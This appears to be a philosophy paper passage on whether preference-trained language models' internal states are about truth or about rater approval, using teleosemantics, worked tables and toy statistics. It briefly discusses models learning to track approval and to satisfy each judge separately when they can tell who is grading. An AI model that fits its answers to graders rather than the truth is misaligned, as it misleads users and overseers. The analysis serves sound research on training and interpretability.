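
The selection that gives a state its function does not have to be biological. Dretske allowed that a state can acquire a function when an animal learns by conditioning. Training a network is similar enough to conditioning that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the function of a set of weights to be its role in reducing the training loss.

Functions can be ambiguous too. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its surroundings are mostly flies. Karen Neander held that the toad's visual state is about small, dark, moving things. Millikan would say it is about food, because the snap succeeds only if food reaches the toad's stomach. The page *teleological accounts of mental content* in PhilPapers, a philosophy index, calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to the approach. The same difficulty arises for a model's states wherever raters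 are right, because a state that detected truth would have earned the same reward as one that detected approval.

An example from Dretske resembles preference training more closely. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that align them with magnetic north. This leads them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Dretske thought that nothing in so simple an organism settles whether the alignment is about the magnetic field or about safe water. An animal that can learn new signs of the same danger is different, because the signs change while the danger stays the same.

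By this reasoning, the states of a network rewarded at different times by lay people, chemists and automatic checks would more plausibly be about truth than those of a network rewarded only by lay people. The judges would make different mistakes, and truth would be what their verdicts had in common. The argument fails if the network can tell who will judge each answer, because it could then learn to satisfy each judge separately.

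Teleosemantics also makes content depend on history. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. It behaves like the original, but no selection or learning shaped its states. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content. If he is right, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states are about. Researchers would then need a record of what training rewarded, as well as tests of the finished network, to determine what its states are about.

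Anyone who uses a state's history to determine its function would also have to decide which part of that history counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines a trait's function. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. Similarly, pretraining might produce a state because it helps to predict factual text, and preference training might then keep the state because it helps to win approval. On a modern-history theory, the state's function could change from predicting text to winning approval.

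### Four candidate contents

If approving of an answer means judging it correct, a state that goes along with truth on ordinary questions could be about at least four things:

- The answer is true.
- These raters would approve of it.
- Well-informed raters would approve of it.
- The answer is true and these raters could check it.

Here, raters count as able to check an answer if they would settle the question given enough time with their materials. QuALITY's hurried readers could have checked their answers against the story but ran out of time. A lay person who has only the acid question and two confident explanations can't check either explanation. If the fourth candidate is right, the state favours neither answer to the acid question.

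The table shows which candidates each result would exclude. This assumes that the network represents the right answer and that the state performs its function reliably. In the last two rows, lay raters and experts make the same error, and only an automatic check reveals it.

| Which answer the state favours | True | Approved by these raters | Approved by well-informed raters | True and checkable |
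|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one, where raters erred in haste | fits | excluded | fits | fits |
| The raters' wrong one, where they erred in haste | excluded | fits | excluded | excluded |
| The right one, where raters erred and could not check | fits | excluded | fits | excluded |
| Neither, where raters erred and could not check | excluded | excluded | excluded | fits |
| The right one, where experts err too | fits | excluded | excluded | excluded |
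| The shared wrong one, where experts err too | excluded | fits | fits | excluded |

The columns for truth and for well-informed approval are the same until the last two rows. When experts set the gold labels, an answer counts as true only if experts approve of it, so questions such as GPQA's can't separate these two candidates, however badly lay raters do. Separating them requires a question that experts get wrong and another method can settle, such as whether a program works when it has passed expert review but fails a test. Even such a question can't separate them if "well-informed" means knowing everything relevant, because those raters would approve of every true answer and no false ones.

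When raters get a question wrong because they hurried, the right answer is both true and checkable, so their error can't show whether a model's state is about what is true or only about what is true and checkable. QuALITY can therefore help show whether a state is about truth or hurried raters' approval, but not what happens to the state when raters could never have checked the answer.

The table assumes that the network knows the chemistry. If it doesn't, a state about truth would also favour neither answer, so without a separate test of the network's knowledge, we can't distinguish ignorance from the fourth candidate. And because a state can misrepresent what it is about, someone who finds a state favouring the raters' wrong answers can still hold that it is about truth and is misfiring. They would then need to explain why it misfires on the same questions that the raters get wrong.

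### How preference training could give states a function tied to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that preference training can cause a model's states to be about the world. They start from an old worry about computers. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up words forever without learning what any of them refers to. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, except that it has lists of numbers instead of words.

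*The Vector Grounding Problem* takes two conditions from theories of content, and its journal version (2026) keeps both. The first is that a state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. A model's states can do this because the people who wrote its training text lived in the world and described it. This link is indirect, but most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, and their thoughts are still about it.

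The second condition is that selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Pretraining makes this hard to establish, because the model succeeds whenever it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) recounts that the philosopher Patrick Butlin had doubted for this reason that a model's outputs could be meaningful.

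Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that developers ask raters to rank answers by norms that usually include truthfulness, and that whether an answer is truthful depends on the world as well as on other text. Training on the rankings therefore gives the model the function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when it produces a false one. In a later blog post, they extend this argument to internal states, saying that states that help the model give true answers survive further training because the information they carry contributes to success.

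*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness can have beliefs, because truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for its states. This is a stronger claim than Coelho Mollo and Millière make, since they do not claim that models understand language or have minds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. They point out that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. The animal's state is still about predators. So showing only that a model errs where raters err would not refute their argument. A stronger challenge comes from asking what the training rewarded.

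### The objection that training rewards only approval

Developers may ask for truthfulness, but the policy receives a score that depends on what raters approved.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, bases an objection on the difference between preference training and natural selection. A frog that snaps at pellets instead of flies goes hungry, so what it needs from the world also corrects it. In preference training, a person reads a text and judges it against their own beliefs. Cojocariu accepts that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy, and that training is a real form of selection. But he argues that it selects text that satisfies the raters, so the model has any connection to the world only through them.

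He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside without protection would kill them. The model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* comes closer to the endorsement-tracking hypothesis. It argues that pretrained states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. It also holds that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at the world, so it does not conclude that models are useless on factual matters.

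The objection can be put in terms of probability. Let $T$ be 1 if an answer is true and $E$ be 1 if raters approve of it. In the simplest kind of preference training,

$$P(\text{reward} \mid T, E) = P(\text{reward} \mid E).$$

Once we know whether raters approved of an answer, knowing whether it was true doesn't help us predict the reward. The frog's case is the reverse, since once we know whether it swallowed food, knowing whether the object looked like a fly doesn't help us predict whether it will starve. If a state's function depends on whatever directly decides success, the frog's state is about food and the model's is about approval.

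Correctness and rater approval are also different targets in practice. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, the policies gave more correct answers, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell.

### The reply that approval depends on the world

Raters approve of "water is H₂O" because it is true and they know it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this as the central difference between preference training and pretraining. Pretraining penalises a sentence for differing from the text that came next, whereas preference training tends to penalise an inappropriate answer because it is inappropriate, so the answer's meaning helps determine which habits the model keeps.

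A model's states may be about truth even if the reward depends on truth only through raters' approval. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares a similar problem about probes with V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Neurons in V1 respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their signals as information about objects. A model's states might likewise respond to signs of approval and still carry information about truth.

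The comparison with vision only partly supports the reply. An animal that acts on a misleading pattern of light will eventually bump into the real object, but when a model is rewarded in training for a falsehood that raters approved, nothing later in the process reverses the reward.

The strength of the reply therefore depends on how often the raters are right. If they judge 95% of pairs correctly, a state that always favours the true answer agrees with them almost as often as one that copies them, and truth explains most of the reward that either state receives. If most raters share an error and only 35% choose the right answer, a state that favours the false answer matches 65% of their votes, compared with 35% for one that favours the true answer. Truth can't explain why training would keep the state that favours the false answer. If raters only guess, their votes don't select for either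 state.

According to teleosemantics, a model's states would then have different functions in different subjects. They would be about truth where raters are reliable, and perhaps about popular belief where raters are misled. In subjects that preference training never touched, what a state is about would depend on whether its function carries over. A state that tracks the truth in graduate chemistry would behave the same whether its function was to detect truth in general or to detect only truths that raters can check, and it just happened to work more widely.

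A model's function could also depend on what its developers intended. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has the function, in Millikan's sense, of producing true and relevant sentences, because its designers intended this. Raters' mistakes would then be like a factory error that misprints a thermometer's scale: the thermometer is still for measuring temperature. But on this view, the gap in rater accuracy is irrelevant to what the model's states are about, since the developers' intention would be the same whichever raters they hired.

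*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts part of both positions. It holds that the connection to the world comes from human activity, as Cojocariu argues, but that training can turn what people have written into stable internal states that affect the model's outputs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in the blog post that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training differs so much from an animal's life. In that case, all four candidates would be wrong. A state might track a feature that helps earn reward but that people have no word for, and that feature might overlap with truth and approval without matching either.

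### From shared errors to approval

If a network favours the wrong answer on many of the questions that raters get wrong, its states could be about approval, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

The network may have learned the raters' misconception from its pretraining text. Its state could then be about what is true, but mistaken, or it could be about what people commonly write. If the network already favours "hydrofluoric" before preference training, its agreement with the raters afterwards is weak evidence about what they taught it. Even if its preference for "hydrofluoric" grows during training, the raters may have strengthened an existing error without changing what the state is about.

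Some questions are also hard for everyone. Imagine 1,000 questions, half of them hard. Raters and the network each miss 60% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones, and neither influences the other.

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters wrong | 185 | 165 |
| Raters right | 165 | 485 |

The network misses 53% of the questions that raters miss and 25% of those they get right. Difficulty alone explains this gap, so it doesn't show that the network is imitating the raters. Comparing their wrong answers would help distinguish imitation from difficulty. On four-option questions where no wrong option is especially tempting, the network and the raters would choose the same wrong option by chance about a third of the time when both are wrong. A much higher figure would suggest a shared belief, though both could have got it from the same text.

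Averages can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a state always favours the true answer to physics questions and the popular answer to nutrition questions. In a test with 50 questions from each subject, all of which raters get wrong, it would favour the true answer half the time. A state that ignored both truth and approval would get the same result.

Fitting the earlier equation for a reward model's score, $S = c + aT + bE$, to all the questions at once can hide a difference between subjects. On a question that raters get wrong, the true answer outscores the false one by $a - b$. If this margin is 1 for physics and −1 for nutrition, the average is 0. A researcher who fitted a single equation to all 100 questions would conclude that truth and approval matter equally everywhere, although only one of them matters in each subject.

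Probes have a related problem. *Representation in large language models* reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes did badly on some negated statements, even after training on the same statements without the negation. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training examples but not more generally. The paper accepts this concern but argues that it isn't specific to probes, since any network can learn a shortcut instead of the feature its trainers intended.

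The reply to Cojocariu should lead us to expect mixtures across subjects, because raters are more reliable in some subjects than in others. If a state favours truth in subjects where the raters who trained it were mostly right, and popular error where they were mostly misled, neither "true" nor "approved" describes it well in every subject. A network could also contain two states, one about truth and one about what raters believe, and use whichever had led to more reward in each subject.
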